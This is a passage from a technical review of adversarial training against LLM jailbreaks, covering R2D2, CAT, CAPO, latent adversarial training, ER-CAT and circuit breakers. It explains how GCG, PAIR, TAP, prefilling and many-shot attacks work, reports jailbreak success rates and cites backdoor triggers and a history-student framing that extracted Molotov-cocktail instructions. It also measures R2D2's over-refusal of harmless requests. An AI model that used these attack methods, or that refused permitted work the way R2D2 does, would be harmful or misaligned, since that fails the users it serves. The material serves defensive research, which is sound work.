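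GCG improves a suffix one token at a time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) sets out a single step. GCG first computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the quantity minimised above) with respect to the embedding of each suffix token. This gives a rough estimate of what would happen if token $v$ replaced the token $s_r$ at position $r$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \;\approx\; \big(E(v)-E(s_r)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{E(s_r)}\mathcal{L}$$

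The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them, measures the true loss for each and keeps the best. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), for example, the suffix has ten tokens, the shortlist has 256 replacements for each position, and each step tests 128 swaps. The search can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help.

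### How R2D2 trains

A full GCG search against a 7-billion-parameter model took the *HarmBench* team about 20 minutes per prompt on one A100 processor. R2D2 attacks eight prompts at each of 500 updates, or 4,000 in all, so a fresh search for each would take more than 1,300 processor-hours. The team borrowed a shortcut from earlier work on fast adversarial training, which is to store the attacks and keep improving them. The entire run, training included, then took about a tenth of that time. Each update works as follows:

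1. R2D2 draws eight prompts at random from a pool of 180. Each stored prompt has its own target string.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each of the eight, using the model as it currently stands, and keeps the improved versions in the pool.
3. It computes the away loss and the toward loss on the improved prompts, with the stored target string as the harmful answer and one fixed refusal as the safe one.
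4. It computes the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat conversations, adds up all three losses with equal weight and updates the model.
5. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool.

On average, 22 or 23 model updates pass between visits to a stored prompt. The model changes in that time and the old suffix may stop working, so the five GCG steps partly repair it. This shortcut relies on the model changing slowly enough that an old suffix is still a better starting point than a new one. A prompt that is never reset gets about 110 GCG steps over the run. The resets keep the pool varied. Without them, the model would see only modified versions of the same 180 strings and might learn to recognise those.

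The two adversarial losses overlap more than their names suggest. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the answer opens with the target string and $p_r$ the probability that it opens with the refusal. An answer can't open with both, so $p_t + p_r \le 1$, and therefore

$$-\log(1-p_t)\;\le\;-\log p_r .$$

The away loss cannot exceed the toward loss. Once the refusal has a probability of 0.99, the away loss is at most about 0.01 and hardly affects training. The away loss matters mostly at the start, when the harmful opening is still likely.

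Both losses concern only how an answer begins. Nothing in them directly penalises a harmful answer that opens in some other way.

### Which attacks R2D2 resists

*HarmBench* tested R2D2 on 400 harmful behaviours: 200 standard requests, 100 contextual requests that come with a supporting document, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The table gives attack success rates in percent for R2D2 and two other models built from the Mistral 7B base model.

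| Test attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix for one request | 69.5 | 69.8 | 5.5 |
| GCG-Multi | Searches for one suffix that works on many requests | 62.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
| GCG-Transfer | Reuses suffixes from searches on Llama 2 and Vicuna | 61.1 | 64.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoPrompt | Searches like GCG but picks candidate tokens differently | 60.5 | 62.7 | 5.5 |
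| Direct request | Uses the plain request, with no attack | 65.8 | 46.3 | 14.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into templates that people wrote | 66.0 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | Recombines human-written jailbreaks | 75.0 | 71.5 | 17.0 |
| PAP | Paraphrases the request with five persuasion strategies | 32.9 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | An attacker model writes prompts, guided by how probable they make the target string | 62.0 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
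| PAIR | An attacker model revises its prompt after each failure | 58.8 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| TAP | An attacker model explores several revisions | 66.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 resists suffixes very well, including those from search methods not used in its training. It also does much better than Zephyr against human jailbreaks, although this result is an average over many templates, and someone who tried them all would succeed more often. The improvement against PAIR and TAP is small, and TAP still obtains harmful answers to three in five requests.

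Like GCG, stochastic few-shot searches for prompts that make a target string probable, but it writes whole prompts in ordinary language, whereas GCG can change only a suffix. Against R2D2, GCG succeeds 5.5% of the time and stochastic few-shot 43.5%. R2D2 therefore seems to have made the harmful opening improbable mainly after prompts that resemble its training attacks. *HarmBench* describes adversarial training of image classifiers as making a model's output change smoothly, and training like R2D2 as restricting what the model can output. The gap between the two attacks counts against this distinction, because the choice of attack would matter little if R2D2 had removed the harmful outputs themselves.

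R2D2 may also have learned to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse. It complied with 48% of the contextual requests when they were plain, 21% when they had a GCG suffix, and none when they had a transferred suffix. The training data may explain this, since the refusals in it came from prompts that GCG had optimised, while the UltraChat conversations had no such strings. The team didn't test whether adding suffixes to harmless requests also makes the model refuse them. Reacting to suffixes can't explain all of R2D2's refusals, because it also refused 99% of the plain standard requests. But a low GCG score doesn't put an upper limit on what an attacker can get from this model, since the attacker can leave the suffix out.

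The Llama 2 chat models, which Meta trained on attacks written by people, have nearly the opposite profile. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter version, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3% and human jailbreaks on 0.8%. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training attack. Both could arguably be called "adversarially trained", but which one is more robust depends on the attack used to test them.

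An average over attacks hides such differences. *HarmBench* ranks R2D2 as the third most robust model by average attack success rate, behind Llama 2 7B and 13B chat, though its detailed results show that Llama 2 70B chat also does better (10.4% against R2D2's 18.9%). Seven of the 16 attacks in that average search for strings of tokens, as R2D2's training attack does. R2D2's average is 2.7% on those seven and 51.7% on stochastic few-shot, PAIR and the two versions of TAP. A benchmark with fewer suffix attacks would have ranked R2D2 lower.

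### The missing control

*HarmBench* concludes that adding R2D2 to Zephyr improves robustness to every attack. However, the team did not add R2D2 to the released Zephyr model. Zephyr 7B Beta went through two stages of training after the Mistral 7B base model. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The team built R2D2 into the code for the supervised stage and left out DPO:

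| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial losses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Zephyr | Yes | No | Yes |
| R2D2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing control | Yes | No | No |

The difference between the first two rows combines the effect of adding the adversarial losses with the effect of removing DPO. Only the third model would separate the two effects. Zephyr's developers aimed their fine-tuning at helpfulness and didn't train the model to avoid harmful answers, so DPO may well have made it more compliant. In that case, part of R2D2's advantage comes from skipping DPO rather than from the adversarial losses.

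The paper acknowledges the mismatch when it discusses general ability. R2D2 scores 6.0 on MT-Bench and Zephyr scores 7.34, but the paper calls that comparison inexact and prefers to compare R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct, which scores 6.5. For robustness, though, it uses Zephyr as the baseline. R2D2 also has a separate problem with refusing harmless requests, which MT-Bench would not reveal.

For the attacks that R2D2 resists least, its measured benefit depends on the baseline. R2D2 lowers the success rate of PAIR by 10.8 percentage points and that of TAP by 5.7 compared with Zephyr, but by only 4.5 and 1.7 points compared with Mistral 7B Instruct. With 400 requests, gaps that small can arise by chance, so these results don't establish that R2D2 protects against PAIR or TAP. Mistral 7B Instruct isn't a proper control either, because it had its own fine-tuning.

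The absence of DPO casts much less doubt on the GCG result. It is very unlikely to explain a success rate of 5.5%, because every other open model in the comparison had a GCG success rate of at least 30%, whatever its fine-tuning.

A further control would be a model trained to refuse plain harmful requests, without any search for suffixes. With no attack, the released Zephyr complied with 83% of the standard requests and R2D2 complied with 1%. R2D2 therefore learned to refuse harmful requests in general as well as to resist suffixes, and ordinary refusal training might have taught general refusal with much less compute. R2D2's better results against human jailbreaks could come largely from this general refusal, but the published results can't separate its effect from that of training on suffixes.

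### Later training on suffixes

Fu and colleagues used GCG to train five open models with a simpler loss:

$$\alpha\,\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x\oplus s)\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

This keeps the toward and utility terms, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between them, and drops the away term. By the inequality above, dropping the away term matters little once the safe answer has become likely, though training may start more slowly. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The study covers only suffix attacks, so it does not show whether such training does better than R2D2 against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

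*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also covers only suffix attacks. Its main evaluation uses 100 samples and two attacks, each with a ten-token suffix. GCG runs for ten rounds, while RandomToken, from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, replaces all ten tokens at random for up to 500 rounds. The paper leaves out PAIR because PAIR may rewrite the whole input, which its training and theory don't cover. That is fair for a claim about suffixes, but the evaluation can't show progress where it is most needed, because R2D2 already resisted suffixes in 2024 and its main weakness was rewritten prompts. Ten rounds of GCG is also a mild test, given that R2D2 can spend over 100 steps on one stored prompt during training.

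RandomToken does help with a different worry, that R2D2's gradients may no longer have pointed GCG towards harmful suffixes. When *HarmBench* ran GCG against R2D2, the loss stayed high, perhaps for this reason or perhaps because few harmful suffixes remained. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that defences for image models could appear robust because their gradients misled the attack, and then fail against a better one. RandomToken avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients, but guessing blindly among so many suffixes is a weak search. The suffixes from other models that failed against R2D2 are similar evidence, but nobody had adapted them to R2D2.

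Other work produces the attacks with less computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the computed gradient in GCG with a predicted one and keeps the other steps. The paper presents this as a way to attack models, but the same substitution should work in R2D2's loop, which uses gradients only to make shortlists. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a second language model to write the suffixes. Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and fine-tuning that model on them, after which it can generate suffixes quickly. Fine-tuning target models on a dataset of its output reportedly made them more robust while keeping their scores high on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Xhonneux and colleagues would presumably call this data augmentation, since the dataset is fixed.

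*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) alternates between updating an attack string and a defence string, much as adversarial training alternates between updating the attack and the model. The developer then places the defence string in front of every user's prompt. The paper reports that the string also protects models other than the one it was optimised on, including closed ones. Unlike adversarial training, prompt adversarial tuning doesn't require the developer to retrain a model.

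## Training on perturbed embeddings and hidden layers

R2D2 uses most of its compute to search for adversarial suffixes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT) avoid that search by using gradients to perturb the embeddings or hidden activations directly. But users can only enter text, so this training protects a deployed model only if resistance to these perturbations carries over to adversarial text.

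### How a vector can stand in for text

A model turns every prompt into embeddings and then into hidden activations, so a jailbreak can affect the model only through these vectors. If training makes the model refuse throughout a region of vectors, it will refuse any text whose vectors fall in that region, including text nobody has thought of yet.

This argument gives little support for CAT, because the region CAT trains on contains hardly any text. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move by only a small fraction of the average embedding length, 5% for Mistral 7B. Two embeddings of average length are that close only if the angle between them is under three degrees, which must be rare for different words. CAT also adds no tokens to the prompt, whereas a GCG suffix adds perhaps 20. Because a chat model processes text from left to right, a suffix can't affect the activations at the tokens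 of the request before it.

Training on embedding attacks can therefore protect against text attacks only if both exploit the same weakness further inside the model. For example, if a suffix and a shifted embedding both weaken an internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, training against the shifted embedding would strengthen that signal and make the suffix less effective.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, make a similar case for attacking hidden layers. They point out that real inputs can't produce every possible hidden state, so an attack on hidden states can trigger a failure without any input that causes it. They don't expect real attackers to have access to the hidden layers, but they argue that training on these attacks might fix failures that developers haven't found.

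### Continuous adversarial training

CAT's limit, $\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon$, applies separately to the vector $\delta_i$ added to each token's embedding, so the attack has more room on a longer prompt. One step of the attack is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big).$$

Here $\hat y$ is again the harmful answer. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every number in the embedding moves by exactly $\alpha$. An embedding of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Mistral 7B, therefore moves a distance of $64\alpha$ per step, regardless of the gradient's size. If the perturbation becomes longer than $\epsilon$, the attack scales it back. CAT takes ten such steps for each harmful prompt. These steps take so little compute that CAT doesn't need R2D2's pool of stored attacks.

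The update then lowers the three-part loss, with a weight of ½ on the toward and away terms and 1 on the utility term. Training uses seven harmless conversations for every harmful request. Even so, the away term tended to dominate in early experiments, and models began to refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switched off the toward term once it fell to 0.5 and the away term once it fell to −5 in most models. If the losses cover whole answers, as in the formula, these cut-offs correspond to a probability of 61% for the refusal and 0.7% for the harmful answer. The paper prints the cut-off with the inequality reversed, so a reimplementation of CAT that followed it would switch a term off while it is still high. The appendix describes the cut-off correctly.

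### CAPO's preference loss

CAPO keeps the embedding attack but changes the loss. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains a model to prefer one answer to another by a fixed margin. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the original model. CAPO computes

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

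and minimises $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. The quantity $h$ compares how strongly the trained model favours the refusal under attack with how strongly the original model favoured it without one. For Gemma 2B, $\beta$ was 0.25, so the target for $h$ is 2. Since $e^2\approx 7.4$, training tries to make the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer 7.4 times as high as they were originally, even though the attack is now in place.

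The fixed target is the main reason CAPO can train without harmless conversations. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, so refusing more firmly always lowers it, whereas CAPO's loss rises again if $h$ exceeds the target. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with the original model keeps the trained model from collapsing into refusing everything.

That protection is only indirect, because the loss includes only harmful prompts and so doesn't measure how the model treats harmless ones. The ratio can also stay on target while both probabilities fall, if the model starts to produce a third kind of answer. Testing is therefore needed to show whether CAPO keeps a model useful.

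The original model receives the prompt without the attack. When the researchers gave both models the attacked prompt in DPO, training became unstable. They suspect the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt are roughly the right target.

### What CAT and CAPO achieved

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on the first 40 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set and on 40 harmless commands they wrote in the same style, such as "Tell me a story". The table gives attack success rates and the share of harmless commands each model answered, both in percent, and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

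| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
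| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.04 |

The results have no error bars, and each request counts for 2.5 points. The paper labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO in its results, although the settings and the discussion both point to CAT. It also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60% in one place and 40% in another, while *HarmBench* had measured 48%.

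Training on perturbed embeddings helps against some attacks that edit the prompt's text rather than its embeddings. CAT lowered the success rate of GCG to 17.5% or less and of AutoDAN to 5% or less on every model. Its effect on PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, depended heavily on the starting model. CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr, but it made no difference on Phi-3-mini, and on Mistral PAIR succeeded on only five fewer of the 40 requests.

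CAPO reduced the success rate of all three attacks on Phi-3-mini to zero. The CAPO run differed from a standard CAT run in its preference loss, its perturbation radius and the number of prompts it attacked during training (about 23,000 versus about 6,200, counting repeats). The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these changes mattered against PAIR.

R2D2 answered fewer than half of the harmless commands, while the CAT version of Zephyr answered almost all of them. The gap was smaller when the researchers put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in chat format. R2D2 refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the unmodified Zephyr refused none. Standard MMLU runs miss such refusals because they leave out the markers that turn a question into a user's message.

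Another attack put 64 examples of a model agreeing to requests before the real request. It succeeded on all 40 requests against the original Mistral and on none against the CAT version. The team judged these answers by hand because some were so unlike human text that the classifier could not judge them reliably. Some of the apparent resistance to this attack may therefore come from gibberish answers rather than refusals.

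Xhonneux and colleagues also trained on harmful requests without attacking them, a control that *HarmBench* lacked. With CAPO's loss and no perturbation, the success rate of GCG fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With the perturbation, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-mini. This is good evidence that the perturbation caused the improvement against GCG under that loss. The control doesn't show whether the same is true against PAIR or with CAT's loss.

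The robustness doesn't seem to come from misleading gradients, which was a worry with R2D2. When the researchers removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, the embedding attack broke every model, so the gradients still pointed toward harmful answers. Anyone who has the weights can therefore get past CAT by using larger perturbations to the embeddings.

Across versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the loss under embedding attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, which is further evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for text attacks. But with that correlation, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all from one base model. The result therefore can't establish that an embedding test predicts resistance to GCG in other models, let alone resistance to PAIR.

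### Untargeted latent adversarial training

LAT moves the attack from the embeddings to a later layer. Casper and colleagues write the part of the model before that layer as $f_{\theta_1}$ and the part after it as $g_{\theta_2}$. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The attack is untargeted, so it needs only the desired output $y_i$, not examples of harmful behaviour. To keep the perturbed activations meaningful, the researchers clip them to the range of values in the current batch.

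The team hoped that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than text does. A dangerous request can be worded in many ways, but those wordings may share some internal representation, and a small change to that representation could have the effect of many different prompts. The choice of layer matters. The team tried several and settled on early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B chat.

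In the language-generation experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts and planted eight trojans, which are memorised responses to a trigger word. After "charlie", for example, the model learned to output a nonsensical sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. They then tried to make it forget the undesirable text and the trojans by fine-tuning it on desirable text alone, in three versions: with random perturbations of the hidden layer, with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings, and with adversarial perturbations of the hidden layer (LAT).

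With texts from BeaverTails, LAT was better than embedding attacks at making the model forget undesirable text but worse at removing the eight trojans. But LAT was better at removing the same trojans when the texts came from Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected replies. In some configurations, all three kinds of training embedded a trojan more deeply. Similarly, training an image classifier on small pixel changes mostly made it less robust to 18 other types of attack.

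These experiments give only limited support for LAT as a defence against jailbreaks, because the team didn't test any jailbreaks. The team also found LAT less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training. There is no principled way to choose the perturbation radius, since nobody knows what a perturbation of a given size means in a hidden layer.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

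Sheshadri and colleagues gave the hidden-layer attack a harmful answer to aim at. For their jailbreak experiments they attacked the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. With $\boldsymbol{\delta}=(\delta_8,\delta_{16},\delta_{24},\delta_{30})$, the attack minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\boldsymbol{\delta})-\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid x,\boldsymbol{\delta})\big),\qquad \|\delta_l\|_2\le\epsilon_l\ \text{ for each layer } l,$$

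and the model's update minimises the same expression with the answers exchanged:

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\boldsymbol{\delta})-\log\big(1-f_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\boldsymbol{\delta})\big)$$

Another term, computed without an attack, preserves ordinary behaviour on harmless chat. The attack has the opposite objective to the update, so it searches for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. CAT's attack optimises only for the harmful answer.

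The attack changes activations only at the prompt's positions, because the attack and the model's training use different answers and a perturbation tied to the words of one would not fit the other. Each attacked layer has its own limit on the perturbation, and later layers also receive the effects of earlier perturbations. Attacking four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than attacking one.

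The paper's main method, RT-EAT-LAT, combines refusal training, embedding attacks like CAT's, and hidden-layer attacks. The table shows its effect on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The numbers are attack success rates in percent. For the trained models, they are means and standard errors over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The many-shot attack combines many examples of compliance with a GCG suffix.

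| Test attack | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 2.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training on plain requests, without attacks, produced most of the improvement against GCG. This seems to contradict the control experiment with CAPO, where training without attacks achieved nothing. The difference may come from the loss. CAPO's loss targets only a modest further shift on plain requests that the model already tends to refuse, while the toward and away terms used by Sheshadri and colleagues have no such target. The difference may also come from their training data, which contained varied refusals written by a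 model. Either way, comparing an adversarially trained model with the original can make gains from ordinary refusal training look like effects of the attacks.

Against PAIR, the perturbations appear to matter much more. Refusal training alone left Llama 3 somewhat more vulnerable than before, whereas adding the perturbations cut the attack's success rate to 3.3%. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

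The Llama 3 experiment can't separate the effect of hidden-layer attacks from that of embedding attacks, because the fully trained model had both. For Llama 2 7B chat, the team also trained a version with embedding attacks only, so comparing it with the full method shows what the hidden-layer attacks add. They report that the full method was the most robust on average. By their main judge, adding hidden-layer attacks can't have improved robustness much, because embedding attacks alone had already cut the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3%, and the other attacks to 1.9% or less. By HarmBench's stricter measure, PAIR still succeeded 17.7% of the time against the embedding-trained model, so there was more room for improvement. None of their jailbreak comparisons include a model trained on hidden-layer attacks alone.

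The Llama 2 experiments also included R2D2, trained from the same starting model as the others. GCG succeeded 0.7% of the time against R2D2 and 1.9% against the embedding-trained model, while PAIR succeeded 6.5% and 3.0% of the time, respectively. As expected, R2D2 was slightly more robust to GCG and the embedding-trained model to PAIR, but the gaps are tiny compared with those in *HarmBench*, where PAIR succeeded against R2D2 48% of the time. Llama 2 chat had extensive safety training before R2D2, unlike the Mistral base model, so the starting model may explain more of R2D2's weakness to PAIR than the original results suggested.

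In a separate comparison on Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT, in which the hidden-layer attack has no harmful target, was about as good as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks are designed to make the model continue from a compliant opening, and targeted LAT trains against compliant answers directly, while untargeted LAT trains only against the loss of the refusal. However, untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance.

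The researchers still found ways to jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand. In one jailbreak, the user claims to be studying twentieth-century history at school and asks about the history of Molotov cocktails and how they are made. This resembles the past-tense rewording that defeated R2D2.

Backdoors test more directly whether perturbing hidden layers can replace training on text the developer doesn't know. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't train on it. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after such a trigger. They fine-tuned the models with DPO, with and without LAT, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", the score with the trigger present was −7.0 originally,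 −1.3 after DPO and 2.8 after DPO with LAT. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the corresponding scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. Neither trigger appeared in the fine-tuning data.

This is stronger evidence than the mixed trojan results from Casper and colleagues, but the problems differed. The backdoors led to harmful answers, which the targeted attack was designed to elicit. The earlier trojans led to arbitrary nonsense sentences, which the attack was not designed to elicit. Hidden-layer training may work better when the input that triggers the bad behaviour is unknown than when the behaviour itself is unknown.

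Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, goes further in specifying the internal change. Instead of searching for a damaging perturbation, it removes a feature associated with refusal. Researchers call this ablation. If a unit vector $r$ represents the feature, the standard way to ablate it from an activation $h$ is

$$h'=h-(r^{\top}h)\,r,$$

which leaves no component of $h$ in the direction of $r$. The model then has to learn to refuse without relying on that feature. The approach makes sense if jailbreaks work by suppressing the same feature. An attack that works in some other way would lie outside what ReFAT simulates.

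### A theory of why embedding training works

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the transfer from embeddings to text. It replaces the language model with a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention that solves regression problems.

Each prompt consists of $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The answers follow $y=w^{\top}x$, with a new $w$ for every prompt, so the model has to infer $w$ from the examples. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each $x$ into $Wx$. During training, the attacker shifts every embedded example by up to $\epsilon$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before the model embeds them, as the counterpart of a jailbreak suffix.

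The exact training problem was too hard to solve, so the researchers replaced its loss with a simpler upper bound, found the best model for that, and then bounded the model's error $R$ under the test attack:

$$R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so for a given embedding matrix, training against larger shifts in the embeddings lowers the bound on the error from shifts in the input. This is how the paper explains why CAT works.

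The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because a useless model can satisfy the bound. In the solution that the researchers derive, if $W$ stays fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero ignores the examples, so the attacker can't affect its predictions, much as a chat model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks. The error from always predicting zero is a constant, which the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term absorbs.

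The simplified test attack also resembles the training attack much more than a jailbreak resembles a shifted embedding. The test and training attacks are both continuous shifts, and a shift of size $\rho$ in the input moves the embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\,\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. Real attackers swap whole tokens or rewrite the prompt. The theory shows that robustness can in principle transfer from embeddings to inputs, but it doesn't explain why training on small shifts protects against prompts whose embeddings lie far away.

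The bound does suggest a way to improve CAT, by making the singular values more equal. Suppose that $W$ has two singular values and $\epsilon=1$. If they are 1 and 3, the part of the bound that depends on them is $(1+81)/(1+1)=41$. If both are 2, it is $32/17$, or about 1.9. The researchers therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss,

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. Four of the attacks search for suffixes, and the other two, PAIR and DeepInception, are written in ordinary language. In the table, the attack success rate is the average over all six. Usefulness is the rate at which another model preferred the answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, after a correction for length.

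| Model | ASR (%): original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness (%): original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

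In the newer runs, CAT does well against text attacks, including PAIR, whose success rate on Mistral fell from 56.0% to 12.2%. In the original CAT experiments, it fell only from 90% to 77.5%. The newer runs used a later version of Mistral, looser cut-offs and trainable matrices in fewer parts of the network. They also made Mistral's answers much worse, so some of the added robustness may reflect a less capable model.

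The evidence is mixed for the paper's conclusion that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT. ER-CAT was more robust and only slightly less useful on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and more useful but slightly less robust on Vicuna and Mistral. On Llama 3.1, which the paper's discussion of the trade-off leaves out, ER-CAT was no more robust than CAT and lost a further 16 points of usefulness. The results on Gemma hardly changed.

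The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty either. CAT gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5, while ER-CAT gave it 0.1. A lower weight would itself tend to make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern for Vicuna and Mistral. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 made little consistent difference, although GCG's success rate on Vicuna rose from 12% at 0.4 to 30% at 0.6. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the singular values matter. The main experiments also kept $\epsilon$ at 0.05, so they don't test the theory's central prediction that a larger radius makes a model more robust.

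## Rerouting harmful representations with circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training searches for a change to the hidden activations that makes a model give a harmful answer. Representation rerouting instead starts with existing harmful answers and trains the model until they produce different activations from the ones they originally produced. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They call the result a model with circuit breakers because the training is meant to stop the model once it starts a harmful answer.

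### The circuit-breaker set and the retain set

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains short harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write them, and removed any example whose wording was close to a standard HarmBench request, because they planned to test on HarmBench. The retain set contains text that the model should keep treating as before. For both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, it included UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

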